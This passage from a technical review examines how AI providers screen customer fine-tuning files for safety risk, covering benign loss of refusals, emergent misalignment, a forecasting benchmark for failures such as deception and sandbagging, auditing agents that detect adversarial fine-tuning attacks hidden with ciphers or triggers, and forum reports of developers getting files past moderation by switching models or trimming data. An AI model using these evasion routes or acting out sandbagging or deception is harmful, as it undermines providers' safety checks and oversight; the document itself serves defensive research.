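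The risk also depended on the training method. Methods that add small trainable parts inside the model, including LoRA, were generally safer than methods that learn an artificial prompt and leave the model unchanged. A provider's ranking of base models may therefore hold only for the training methods used to produce it.

Taraghi and colleagues also fine-tuned 96 versions on CodeAlpaca and found no significant difference in safety between matched coding and conversational runs. This could mean that the type of data hardly matters, or that the average hides opposite effects. In Wu and colleagues' results, CodeAlpaca and Dolly differ by only about 4 points on average over the four models, because large changes for individual models partly cancel out.

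### Emergent misalignment

The tests so far measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on data with a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave in many unrelated situations. The best-known example is the models trained on insecure code, which gave harmful replies even to messages such as "I am bored".

Benign degradation starts from data with no such flaw, but the boundary is not sharp. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built two training sets from the same chemistry questions on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, one with the highest-rated answers and one with the lowest-rated. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the high-rated ones caused some too.

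### Forecasting failures before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) turned the second claim into a prediction task. Given a base model, a dataset and a type of failure, a forecaster must estimate the probability that fine-tuning will meaningfully increase that failure. The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, including compliance with harmful requests, deception, sycophancy (flattering the user) and sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work).

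Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one field, such as invented statistics in medical answers. Chen and colleagues kept only examples that a monitoring model did not flag as unsafe. Six more datasets contain questions with accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy. The other 16 come from two public training collections, and most of them have examples of a failure mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

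To measure each failure, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option apiece, and sampled 20 answers to each from the model before and after fine-tuning. The correct forecast is "yes" if the increase passes two tests. It must be statistically significant across the 200 questions, and it must exceed

threshold = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change that the same model shows after fine-tuning on the six accurate datasets. They chose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless runs would pass.

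Suppose harmless fine-tuning raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 3. The threshold is 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3 points. A file can count as a "yes" if it raises the rate by 2 points, but not if it raises it by only 1.

The threshold separates the effect of the data from the drift that any fine-tuning causes. It also makes the answers hard to compare between models, because a model that normally drifts very little can get a "yes" for a tiny change. About 15% of the "yes" cases outside the harmless datasets involved an increase of less than one percentage point.

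### The forecaster's four inputs

Chen and colleagues first have a language model, GPT-5, read a sample of the dataset and write a short report on any bad patterns and how common they are. A second model then rates how consistently the data would teach each failure. The forecast combines four numbers:

- a: how often this failure appeared after fine-tuning in the training cases.
- c: the second model's rating for this failure.
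- b: the highest rating for any failure, which measures how broadly corrupting the data are.
- m: how often the base model already chooses the misaligned option for this failure.

Each number is measured in standard deviations from its average. The formula, a logistic regression, is

z = −1.97 + 0.96a + 2.40b − 0.50c − 0.19m
probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability is 12% if all four inputs are average, and 71% if a, b and c are each one standard deviation above average. Ratings b and c are almost identical across the data, and removing c leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the negative weight on c does not mean that a high c rating makes a failure less likely.

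Only m depends on the base model. In the 71% case, switching to a base model that scores one standard deviation higher on m lowers the forecast only slightly, to 67%. The label counts only the increase over the starting rate, so a base model that already misbehaves more often gets a slightly lower forecast. A provider that chooses the model with the lowest forecast could therefore end up with one that misbehaved more often before fine-tuning.

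### Accuracy of the forecasts

The test covered five base models and nine datasets not used to fit the formula. These models, which include GPT-4.1, were the most capable in the benchmark, so the test simulates predicting a new model's behaviour from weaker models. Of the 426 test cases, 95 were "yes". The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5.

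| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The base model predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Best language model asked directly | 0.653 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the task | 0.682 |
| How common the failure is, and nothing else | 0.713 |
| Language models shown results from weaker models on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the four inputs | 0.785 |
| The four inputs combined by the formula | 0.801 |

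Reading the dataset carefully was therefore more useful than seeing what the same dataset had done to weaker models. The formula's accuracy is still modest for decisions about individual customers. It was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in the answers among the 12 weaker models. The dataset accounted for 33%, the base model for 19% and the type of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% includes both the pair term and random error in the labels, so the pair term's share is probably less than 40%. Even so, the dataset alone leaves most of the variation unexplained, which counts against using the same score for every model.

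The formula captures little of this remainder. For a given dataset, its AUROC was 0.841 with or without the two ratings of the data, so the ratings did not help predict which models would develop which failures. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the formula, their best method on a benchmark of model-dataset pairs, as mainly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model.

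### Comparison with OpenAI's filter, and a test on real data

Chen and colleagues report that their method finds problematic examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter misses. Their method removed 244 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter. This comparison is indirect because they did not run both systems on the same labelled examples and count the errors of each.

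One experiment compared an ordinary language-model classifier's performance with and without the forecaster's findings. The test file was half accurate answers, a quarter sycophantic business advice and a quarter deliberately weak help with coding. Giving the classifier the findings raised the share of weak coding answers it caught from 2% to 21%. Part of the difference came from the wording of the original instructions, since the classifier caught 9% without any findings when the instructions were neutral. All the versions missed most of the weak coding answers.

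The next table shows how much fine-tuning on the filtered UltraChat data increased base models' rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failures.

| Base model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | Same number removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

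The filter worked better than random removal for two models and worse for GPT-4.1, although it removed the same conversations each time. This could be another effect that depends on the combination of model and data, but most of the differences are too small to matter much in practice. A fourth model, Qwen3.6 27B, showed almost no increase with any version of the data.

Filtering the data also had no clear benefit in conversation. Chen and colleagues had an automated auditor, Petri, talk to versions of GPT-4.1 for up to 30 turns while a judge rated how concerning their behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The difference between the last two is small enough to be due to chance.

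UltraChat may contain too little harmful material for a filter to make much difference. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of the conversations with sycophantic advice, their filter reduced the increase in misaligned answers by 26% for Qwen3.5 4B and by 59% for Nemotron.

### Predictions from activations

Chen and colleagues designed their method to work without access to a model's internals, because outsiders cannot inspect models such as GPT-4.1. A provider that hosts its own models can inspect them and could use a more specific signal. Chen and colleagues mention a method by Wang and colleagues that averages the representations of the candidate data and injects the result into the base model as it runs. This gives a prediction for a specific model and dataset without any training, which is much closer to what routing requires.

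Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that a base model's activations can help predict how it will behave after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on flawed data, such as risky financial advice, and used the earlier activations to predict how harmless the answers to each question would be. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions.

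Providers cannot yet use this method to screen requests. To fit the predictions, Zhang and colleagues needed scores from the fine-tuned models, which a provider does not have before training. The method also predicts which questions a damaged model will answer badly, but a provider first needs to know whether a file will damage the model.

They also found that test questions whose representations overlapped more with those of the training prompts changed in more similar ways during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, the overlap before training explained about 84% of the variation in this similarity, but in the final layer it explained only 26%. This result could be more useful, because a provider might use the overlap to choose which topics to test most thoroughly. The overlap would not show whether the changes were harmful, because it uses only the prompts, and harm depends largely on the answers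 in the customer's file.

### Choosing among base models

If the dataset and the base model contributed to risk mainly separately, with little interaction between them, a provider could fine-tune each base model on a few typical files, test the results and recommend the most robust model to everyone. In the first table of this section, that model is Gemma 3. It has the lowest attack success rate on three of the four datasets and is 3.2 points above the lowest on CodeAlpaca. Routing each file to its best model would therefore lower the average attack success rate by only 0.8 points compared with always choosing Gemma 3. Routing could be more valuable with a larger catalogue of models and more specialised files.

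If the pair term is large, a provider should calculate the score with each base model it might use, as the LARF results suggest. It should also check that the scores predict which model a given file will damage least. Most published tests instead check whether a score picks out the most damaging examples for one model.

The safest model may also do the customer's task less well. After fine-tuning on MathInstruct, Gemma 3 answered 1.7% of harmful prompts and solved 76.6% of maths test problems, while Gemma 2 answered 2.3% and solved 80.3%. Few customers would want to give up 3.7 points of accuracy to lower the rate of harmful answers by 0.6 points. A sensible rule would be to set a limit on the predicted attack success rate and pick the model below it that does the task best. With a limit of 5%, that would be Gemma 2.

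Choosing between models is harder when the safety gap is large. After fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, Qwen3 answered 29.8% of harmful prompts and Phi-3 answered 48.2%, but Phi-3 solved 51.9% of the problems in a programming test and Qwen3 only 45.1%. A provider could keep the customer on Phi-3 and filter the data instead of switching models. With Wu and colleagues' filter, Phi-3 answered 34.8% of harmful prompts and solved 53.7% of the programming problems. Qwen3 with filtered data answered 19.8% and solved 46.2%, so it was still safer than Phi-3 but scored 7.5 points lower on the programming test.

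## From a score to accept, reject or reroute

Most published scores rank the examples within one dataset so that researchers can remove a fixed share of them. Wu and colleagues, for instance, remove the riskiest 20%, so a file of 1,000 recipes and a file of 1,000 bomb-making instructions would each lose 200 examples. The ranking shows only which examples are riskier than others in the same file, but a provider has to decide about the whole file.

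To decide whether to accept, reject or reroute a request, the provider must first combine the example scores into one number. It must then find out how much damage to expect at each value.

### Combining example scores

The simplest ways to combine the examples' scores are to take the mean, the maximum or the share above a threshold. These methods can give completely different results. The table applies them to three invented files of 1,000 examples each, with scores from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

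| File | Mean | Maximum | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: 985 examples score 0.1 and 15 score 0.8 by mistake | 0.11 | 0.8 | 1.5% |
| Partly harmful: 950 score 0.1 and 50 score 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Slightly risky throughout: all score 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0% |

The share of examples above the threshold separates the harmless file from the partly harmful one most clearly, but it misses the third file. The mean identifies the third file but barely distinguishes the other two. The maximum is nearly the same for the first two files, and it tends to rise with file size because more examples mean more chances of an error.

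Wu and colleagues use a maximum when they score short segments of an answer, because harmless words nearby would otherwise dilute a brief risky phrase. That makes sense for a segment of a few words, but over a whole file the maximum would mostly reflect the scorer's worst mistake.

The third file matters because benign degradation may come from many examples that each push the model slightly towards compliance. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* found that the damage is not simply the sum of these small risks. The mean and the share also don't account for the size of the file or the number of passes over it. A provider would probably do better to combine several of these measures and learn their weights from past training runs.

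### Why one flag cannot mean rejection

Suppose a screen wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless examples. A harmless file of 1,000 examples would then produce about 15 flags. If the errors were independent, the chance of no flags at all would be 0.985¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 3.7 million, and even a harmless file of 50 examples would have a 53% chance of at least one flag. A provider that rejected any file with a flag would therefore reject almost every customer with a large file.

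The provider could instead reject files with unusually many flags. A harmless file of 1,000 examples would usually have between 7 and 23 flags. If the screen catches 90% of harmful examples, a file of the same size with 50 harmful examples would have about 59 flags and stand out. One with 10 would have about 24, which would be hard to distinguish from a harmless file's count.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an attack file in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial and confirmed that the attack still worked.

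Real errors are also correlated. A screen that mistakes descriptions of symptoms for self-harm might flag 15% of a hospital's file, or 150 of 1,000 examples. The hospital would then look more dangerous by count alone than the attacker with 50 harmful examples.

### Calibration across datasets

A score is calibrated if its values match what happens. Of all the requests with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to damage the model. To calibrate a similarity score, a provider would have to:

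- fine-tune each base model on many files like the ones its customers send, including harmless files from fields with alarming vocabulary;
- measure the loss of safety after each run and decide how large a loss is unacceptable;
- fit a curve that converts the score into the probability of an unacceptable loss;
- test the curve on new files, and repeat the work when the base model or the training method changes.

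Chen and colleagues come closest to this by forecasting whether fine-tuning will increase a particular failure. Their formula's forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 11 to 12 points for leading language models asked directly. The formula's accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 training cases, so the amount of data required may be manageable. However, they tested only training files with 1,000 examples each.

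Their results also show that a good ranking is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula when given the same inputs, but its probabilities were much worse. Its Brier score was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. About 22% of the test cases were "yes", and a forecaster who answered 22% every time would have scored 0.173, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

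A provider also needs many harmless files to measure its false-positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it would have to screen about 300 independent harmless files without one false alarm, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

Egler and colleagues gave a language model tools for reading the training file and questioning the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. This agent audited eight attacks and five harmless jobs 20 times each. With a threshold of 9, it caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, or one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. Detection fell to 6.2% when the researchers allowed no false alarms, so the measured detection rate depended heavily on a single harmless audit.

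### Unstable safety tests

Calibration also depends on reliable measurements of the loss of safety. Fraser and colleagues found that these measurements vary even when the data and settings stay the same. They fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested 150 saved versions on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes over Dolly, Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A provider with a limit of 78% would have labelled the same dataset safe after one run and dangerous after the other.

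A spread of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Averaging five runs would reduce the error to just under 2 points but require five times as much training. Testing one finished model repeatedly also gave different results. In one test, a fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user for requesting an insult aimed at Asian students, but in another it wrote the insult.

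A fine-tuned model can also appear unsafe because its answers no longer make sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained models on tasks with checkable answers, including ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. After training on ARC, Qwen3 4B often answered harmful prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B.

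At least part of that increase came from a loss of ability, not a greater willingness to help with harmful requests. A provider that calibrated on these results would learn to reject harmless multiple-choice files. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of answers alongside their safety.

The choice of test or judge can also reverse the verdict. After training on school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer harmful answers as training continued, while a judge that checked for compliance generally flagged more.

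This may explain why findings about longer training seem to conflict. Fraser and colleagues, who used the compliance judge, found that harmfulness rose or stayed level with more passes over the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who mainly used Llama Guard, found that safety usually fell in the first two passes and then recovered.

A cautious provider could label a file dangerous only if several tests and judges agree, and leave borderline cases out of the calibration. But the resulting curve would be least reliable for borderline requests, where the provider most needs it.

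### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests, of which 50 are malicious. The screen catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate ones. The results are:

true alarms = 0.90 × 50 = 45
false alarms = 0.02 × 9,950 = 199
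share of flags that are right = 45 / (45 + 199) ≈ 18%

For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

The next table keeps the invented figure of 50 malicious requests in 10,000 but adds the error rates that Egler and colleagues measured. Only the version of their agent that just read the training file is relevant to screening before training, because the full version also queried the fine-tuned model.

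| Screen | Malicious requests caught | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Agent with all tools | 56.2% | 1% | 28 | 100 | 22% |
| Agent reading the file only | 23.1% | 1% | 12 | 100 | 10% |
| Agent reading the file only | 43.1% | 5% | 22 | 498 | 4% |

These figures assume that real attacks resemble the eight in the experiment and that real customers resemble the five harmless jobs, which is doubtful.

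Rarity also affects forecasts that were calibrated on a different mix of cases. In Chen and colleagues' test, 22% of the cases were "yes". If only 1% of a provider's cases are "yes", a forecast of 71% should drop to about 8%, assuming the "yes" and "no" cases otherwise look the same as in the test. To calculate this, the provider multiplies the forecast's odds by the new base odds and divides by the old ones, which gives 2.45 × 0.0101 / 0.287 ≈ 0.086, or a probability of 8%.

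Some legitimate requests are flagged correctly because the training would weaken the model's refusals. Egler and colleagues' agent gave high scores to several benign jobs, including one that trained a model on Kashmiri. That model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The customer in such a case has done nothing wrong, and rejecting the request would punish them for a problem that the provider might be able to fix.

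### Choosing a response

**Rerouting to another base model** suits a harmless-looking file that is likely to damage the chosen model much more than it would an alternative. The customer may lose accuracy on the task, as the comparison of base models showed. Customers may already be switching models to get round a refusal. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer wrote that OpenAI refused a file for every GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model but accepted it for the older GPT-3.5.

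Filtering out risky examples works best if a few of them account for most of the risk and the file is large enough to spare them. A developer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* reported cutting a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, partly by deleting lines that mentioned politics. A small file loses less if the provider masks the risky parts of answers instead of removing whole examples.

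Neither approach works when the flagged examples are the purpose of the file. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) reports that Microsoft refused a file because 70 lines contained violence, but the customer needed those lines to train a classifier. In such a file, the violence is probably in the texts to classify and the answers are harmless labels. A screen that judged the answers separately might have passed the file.

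**Adding safety examples or using a protected training procedure** suits a request that appears legitimate but has a middling score, because the customer can keep the data and the chosen model. The mixing experiment by Yi and colleagues suggests that safety examples work well if little of the file is harmful but poorly if a quarter of it is.

Protected training can also fail. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which compares the change fine-tuning makes to a model's weights with the difference between the model's safety-trained and pre-trained-only versions. Where the change points too far from that difference, it keeps only the part that lines up with it. The table shows the most accurate version of each model, with all figures in per cent.

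| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 68.5 | 6.9 | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1 | 3.6 | 69.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, maths | 76.8 | 7.0 | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7 | 5.7 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

On maths, SafeLoRA made both models safer with little or no loss of accuracy, but on science both models became less accurate and gave more harmful answers. A provider would therefore have to test the protected model too, to check that the procedure worked.

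Fraser and colleagues' results suggest another option, which is to have the base model rewrite the customer's answers before training. Llama 3.2 1B was much less harmful after training on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions than after training on the original answers. But this would not help a customer whose answers contain facts or a style the base model lacks.

**Stricter tests after training** suit requests with an uncertain score, if the provider is willing to pay for the run. The tests should reflect the customer's training file, because some attacks appear only when a prompt contains the right cipher or trigger. At a 1% false-positive rate, Egler and colleagues' agent caught 20.3% of attacks when it could read the file and question the models. A standard set of harmful prompts raised this to 35.6%, and a set the agent could adapt to the file raised it to 47.7%.

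**Human review.** A reviewer can often tell from the context that a file about fraud is for training bank staff. In the invented example, reviewers would receive 244 flagged files. If they confirmed 90% of the malicious files and wrongly confirmed 10% of the others, about 60 files would remain flagged, of which 40 (two-thirds) would be malicious. Review is less helpful for benign degradation, because nobody can tell from reading a list of health tips how much it will weaken a model's refusals.

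Rejection is easiest to justify when a reviewer has confirmed that the file is meant to produce harmful answers, or when the trained model fails its tests even with protection. A similarity score alone is weak grounds for rejection because no published score is calibrated well enough for that decision.

### Weighing the two errors

If a provider can only accept or reject a request, it should reject when accepting would do more expected harm than rejecting. In the invented example, 45 of the flagged requests are malicious and 199 are legitimate, so rejecting all of them is worthwhile only if accepting a malicious request does more than 199/45, or about 4.4, times as much harm as rejecting a legitimate one.

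A cheap intermediate response changes the calculation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that accepting a damaging request costs 100 units and rejecting a legitimate one costs 10. Protected training costs 1 unit and prevents 90% of the harm. For a flagged request with an 18% chance of being damaging, the expected costs are:

accept: 0.18 × 100 = 18
reject: 0.82 × 10 = 8.2
protect: 1 + 0.18 × 10 = 2.8

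With these costs, accepting is best when the risk is below about 1%, protection between about 1% and 45%, and rejection above 45%. The exact limits depend on the invented costs, but if protection costs little and usually works, a provider should reject only a few requests.

The harm from a wrong decision varies between customers. A missed attack could give a model that helps with serious crimes to someone who wants one, although the provider may still catch it through tests after training and monitoring. A retailer's chatbot with slightly weaker refusals is less dangerous. Wrongful rejection can also do more than delay a customer. OpenAI's remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs only until January 2027, so a customer who is refused near the end may have no time to correct the file.

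### Evidence of wrongful rejection

The available evidence is mostly complaints on support forums about content checks, not similarity scores. In one unverified complaint, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer said that OpenAI refused a file although its public moderation tool had flagged nothing, but later in the post wrote that "hardly anything was flagged". The developer asked whether OpenAI adds up small risks across a file, but the only response was another user's report of the same problem.

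In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) described a similar refusal by Microsoft for violent content. Two moderation tools can reasonably disagree, so these complaints don't prove that the refusals were wrong, but they do show that customers cannot rely on the public tool to predict the decision.

The thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* gives stronger evidence of an error. A developer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans, and the model failed OpenAI's safety test. The developer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, with the same data, seed and settings, and that failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem and suggested retrying in a day or two.

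Other cases are harder to judge. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a developer had trained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble. The developer then used the same answers for preference training, which also requires 1,000 worse answers for comparison, and OpenAI blocked the result. The new data or method could have made the model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several developers reported that the safety test had crashed. This was a technical fault, not a judgement about their data, but it also left them without a usable model.

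A check can identify content correctly but misjudge its purpose. While Fraser and colleagues were testing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. The researchers attributed the warning to 10 of their 440 test questions, which asked for text promoting political beliefs. They could not resolve the matter before their deadline and dropped those questions. This case concerned the use of the models, not a training file.

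None of these reports gives a rate of wrongful rejection, because people rarely post about files that pass. They also can't show whether customers in medicine or security face more refusals than others. Microsoft's description of the checks gives no rejection rates, overall or by field.

Breaking down the rates by field matters because an average can hide a large difference between fields. Suppose 5% of legitimate requests are medical. If the screen wrongly flags 10% of those and 1.6% of all the others, the overall false-positive rate is about 2%.

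### Explanation and appeal

A useful explanation would show the customer what to change. The Microsoft notice that Ayala quoted included the category of harm and the number of violent lines. OpenAI's notice, as quoted in the forum posts, does not identify any examples.

Similarity scores are harder to explain. A provider could show the customer the highest-scoring examples and describe the harmful material they resemble. But for benign degradation, the customer might see only a list of ordinary health tips next to a request for something illegal. Reporting calibration results for comparable files would be more informative, such as "similar files raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 30%". The provider would have to limit the detail, since malicious customers could use it to adapt their files.

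An appeal needs someone to look at the evidence again. Microsoft stores only whether a fine-tuned model is deployable, and does not keep the training data as part of the test. This protects the customer's privacy, but a reviewer would have to rerun the test to check the result. In its failure notices, Microsoft tells customers to fix or review the data and resubmit, and the page does not describe a way to contest the decision. When OpenAI blocked the preference-trained GPT-4o model, its developer wrote that they did not know how to get help.

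OpenAI's rules are stricter still for another type of block. According to its *Safety checks*, the company may block individual end users over suspicious biological or chemical activity and "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". Fine-tuning customers would need a better remedy, because many flags are likely to be wrong. The provider could, for example, train a model on the disputed file in isolation, test it several times and release it only if it passes.

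Trial runs would also help calibrate the threshold. A provider that rejects a file before training never finds out whether the model would have failed, so it cannot identify false positives from its records. Appeals would uncover some, but only from customers who complain. If the provider ran trials on a random sample of rejected files, with the customers' permission, it could estimate how often its rejections are wrong and adjust the threshold.

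## What screening costs

A provider that screens requests pays to score every file, and most files come from legitimate customers. The computing has four parts:

- preparing the reference data, such as anchor examples, once for each model that calculates scores;
- embedding the customer's data, which means running each example through a model to get its representation or gradient;
- comparing the results with the reference data;
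- repeating the work for each candidate base model.

Embedding usually takes most of the computation for each request, and comparison takes very little. Hsiung and colleagues compared every safety example with every customer example, which for Alpaca meant 52,000 × 7,774, or about 404 million, cosine similarities. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, that takes roughly 3.3 trillion operations. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token, so processing a single text of about 240 tokens takes as many. Reducing each dataset to a mean vector first makes the comparison even faster.

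Preparing the reference data can take more work than its size suggests. Wu and colleagues use only 200 reference answers, but they first have to find the layers that most affect refusals. They do this with LARF's procedure, which tests four altered versions of each layer on 110 prompts. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so the procedure generates 32 × 4 × 110 = 14,080 short answers, about the number of examples in Dolly. The provider can reuse the result for every later customer.

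Calibration may take more time than all the other preparation, because the provider has to train and test models to learn what the scores mean. If it trained each of four base models on each of 200 files, and each run took eight minutes including the test, calibration would take about 107 hours.

The computation needed to add a candidate base model depends on the method. Hsiung and colleagues represent all the texts with one reference model, so each further candidate requires one more dot product once its safety data are ready. LARF works best with the base model's own representations, so the provider has to embed the customer's file again for each candidate. Wu and colleagues calculate one score from three fixed models and reuse it for every base model. This saves computation, but the shared score cannot help the provider choose between candidates.

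### Forward passes, gradients and extra models

A forward pass runs a text through the model once and produces a representation of the text. To get a gradient, the provider must also run a backward pass, which works back through the layers from the model's error. According to Reddy and colleagues, a backward pass normally takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so getting a gradient takes about three times as much compute as getting a representation from the same model.

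| Score | Work for each customer example | Extra models or training |
|---|---|---|
| Hsiung and colleagues | Forward pass | A reference model without safety training |
| LARF | Forward pass | None |
| Direction for compliance | Forward pass | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Forward pass through each of three models | Three source models |
| He and colleagues, gradients | Forward and backward pass | None |
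| Reddy and colleagues | Forward pass and a short backward pass | A small scoring model |
| Movement of the weights | One training step | Two altered versions of the base model |
| *SEAL* | Repeated passes while the ranker trains | A ranker for each model and dataset |

Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks for their short backward pass because two gave noticeably worse results in a test on maths questions, and six or eight gave little improvement. Their compression reduces each layer's gradient to 64 numbers, compared with 1,024 in an earlier method. A provider could store gradients this small and later compare them with a new anchor set without running the model again.

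### Measured running times

Wu and colleagues timed six methods of preparing about 14,000 Dolly examples for fine-tuning Gemma 2 27B. Two of the methods, TOSS and a version of their own, ignore risky parts of answers during training instead of removing whole examples. TOSS uses a pair of reference models to score individual tokens. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Method | Time (minutes) | Peak memory (GB) | Seconds per example |
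|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, whole examples | 64 | 47.9 | 0.27 |
| Wu and colleagues, parts of answers | 118 | 58.1 | 0.51 |
| LARF | 133 | 65 | 0.57 |
| He and colleagues, two-sided gradients | 503 | 168 | 2.2 |
| TOSS | 675 | 242 | 2.9 |
| *SEAL* | 835 | 291 | 3.6 |

The methods may differ more in total computing than in running time. The server had four GPUs with 96 GB of memory each. The first three methods in the table could each fit on one GPU, but *SEAL* needed more memory than three GPUs have. If it used all four throughout, it took about 56 GPU-hours, compared with about one for the fastest method.

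These measurements come from the developers of the fastest method, and nobody appears to have repeated them. The developers do not report how many GPUs each run used or whether the times include preparing the reference data. The table also omits SOT, the strongest competing method in their filtering tests.

The choice of base model also favours the paper's method. Its three source models have about 22 billion parameters in total, while LARF ran on the 27-billion-parameter model that was about to be fine-tuned. For a small base model such as Qwen3 4B, LARF would need far less computing, but the three source models would need the same amount.

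The methods that needed more compute were not more accurate in these tests. When the older methods filtered Dolly using the base model's own signals, the average attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 24.4% with SEAL and 19.8% with two-sided gradients. Both rates were higher than with LARF or the fastest method.

The size of the scoring model can affect speed more than whether the method uses gradients. Reddy and colleagues calculated gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. That is about 32 examples per second on each GPU, compared with fewer than four for the fastest method in the table. The comparison is rough because the hardware and texts differed.

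### Screening compared with training and testing

A provider could skip the forecast, train the model and test it before release. Most requests are legitimate, so it will have to train and test a model for most customers anyway. The screen saves computing only on the requests it stops. If S is the cost of screening a request, R the cost of training and testing a model, and p the share of requests the screen stops, screening saves computing when

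S < p × R.

In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples for five passes took three minutes. If the safety test takes another five minutes, each trial takes eight. A screen that stops 2.4% of requests, as in the earlier example with 244 flags among 10,000, would then save an average of 0.024 × 8 minutes, or about 12 seconds, per request, so it must run faster than that to save time overall. At the rates in the table, the fastest method would need 27 seconds for 100 examples and *SEAL* would need six minutes. Running the trial on every request without screening would therefore take less time, and it would also measure the loss of safety directly.

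This result depends on the number of GPUs, which Hsiung and colleagues do not give for the three-minute runs. If they used eight, the training took 24 GPU-minutes, and the limit for the screen would rise to about 42 GPU-seconds. The fastest method would then use slightly less GPU time than the trial, not counting calibration.

Three passes of ordinary training use about as much compute as nine forward passes, since each includes a backward pass. Scoring the whole file once with the same model therefore uses about a ninth as much compute as training. This ratio is the same for 100 examples or 100,000, so a larger file does not automatically make screening worthwhile. Screening saves compute overall only if it stops more than 11% of requests, not counting the compute used by the test.

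Screening becomes cheaper than a trial in three situations:

- **The scoring model is much smaller than the base model.** A forward pass through a model with 0.6 billion parameters costs about 1/45 as much as one through a model with 27 billion. Compared with three passes of training, scoring costs about 1/400 as much, so it could pay for itself by stopping one request in 400.
- **The provider is choosing between several base models.** Trials on four candidates take four training runs, and the customer will use only one of the resulting models.
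- **A sample of the file is enough.** Training has to read every example, but the provider can estimate an average score from 1,000 of them.

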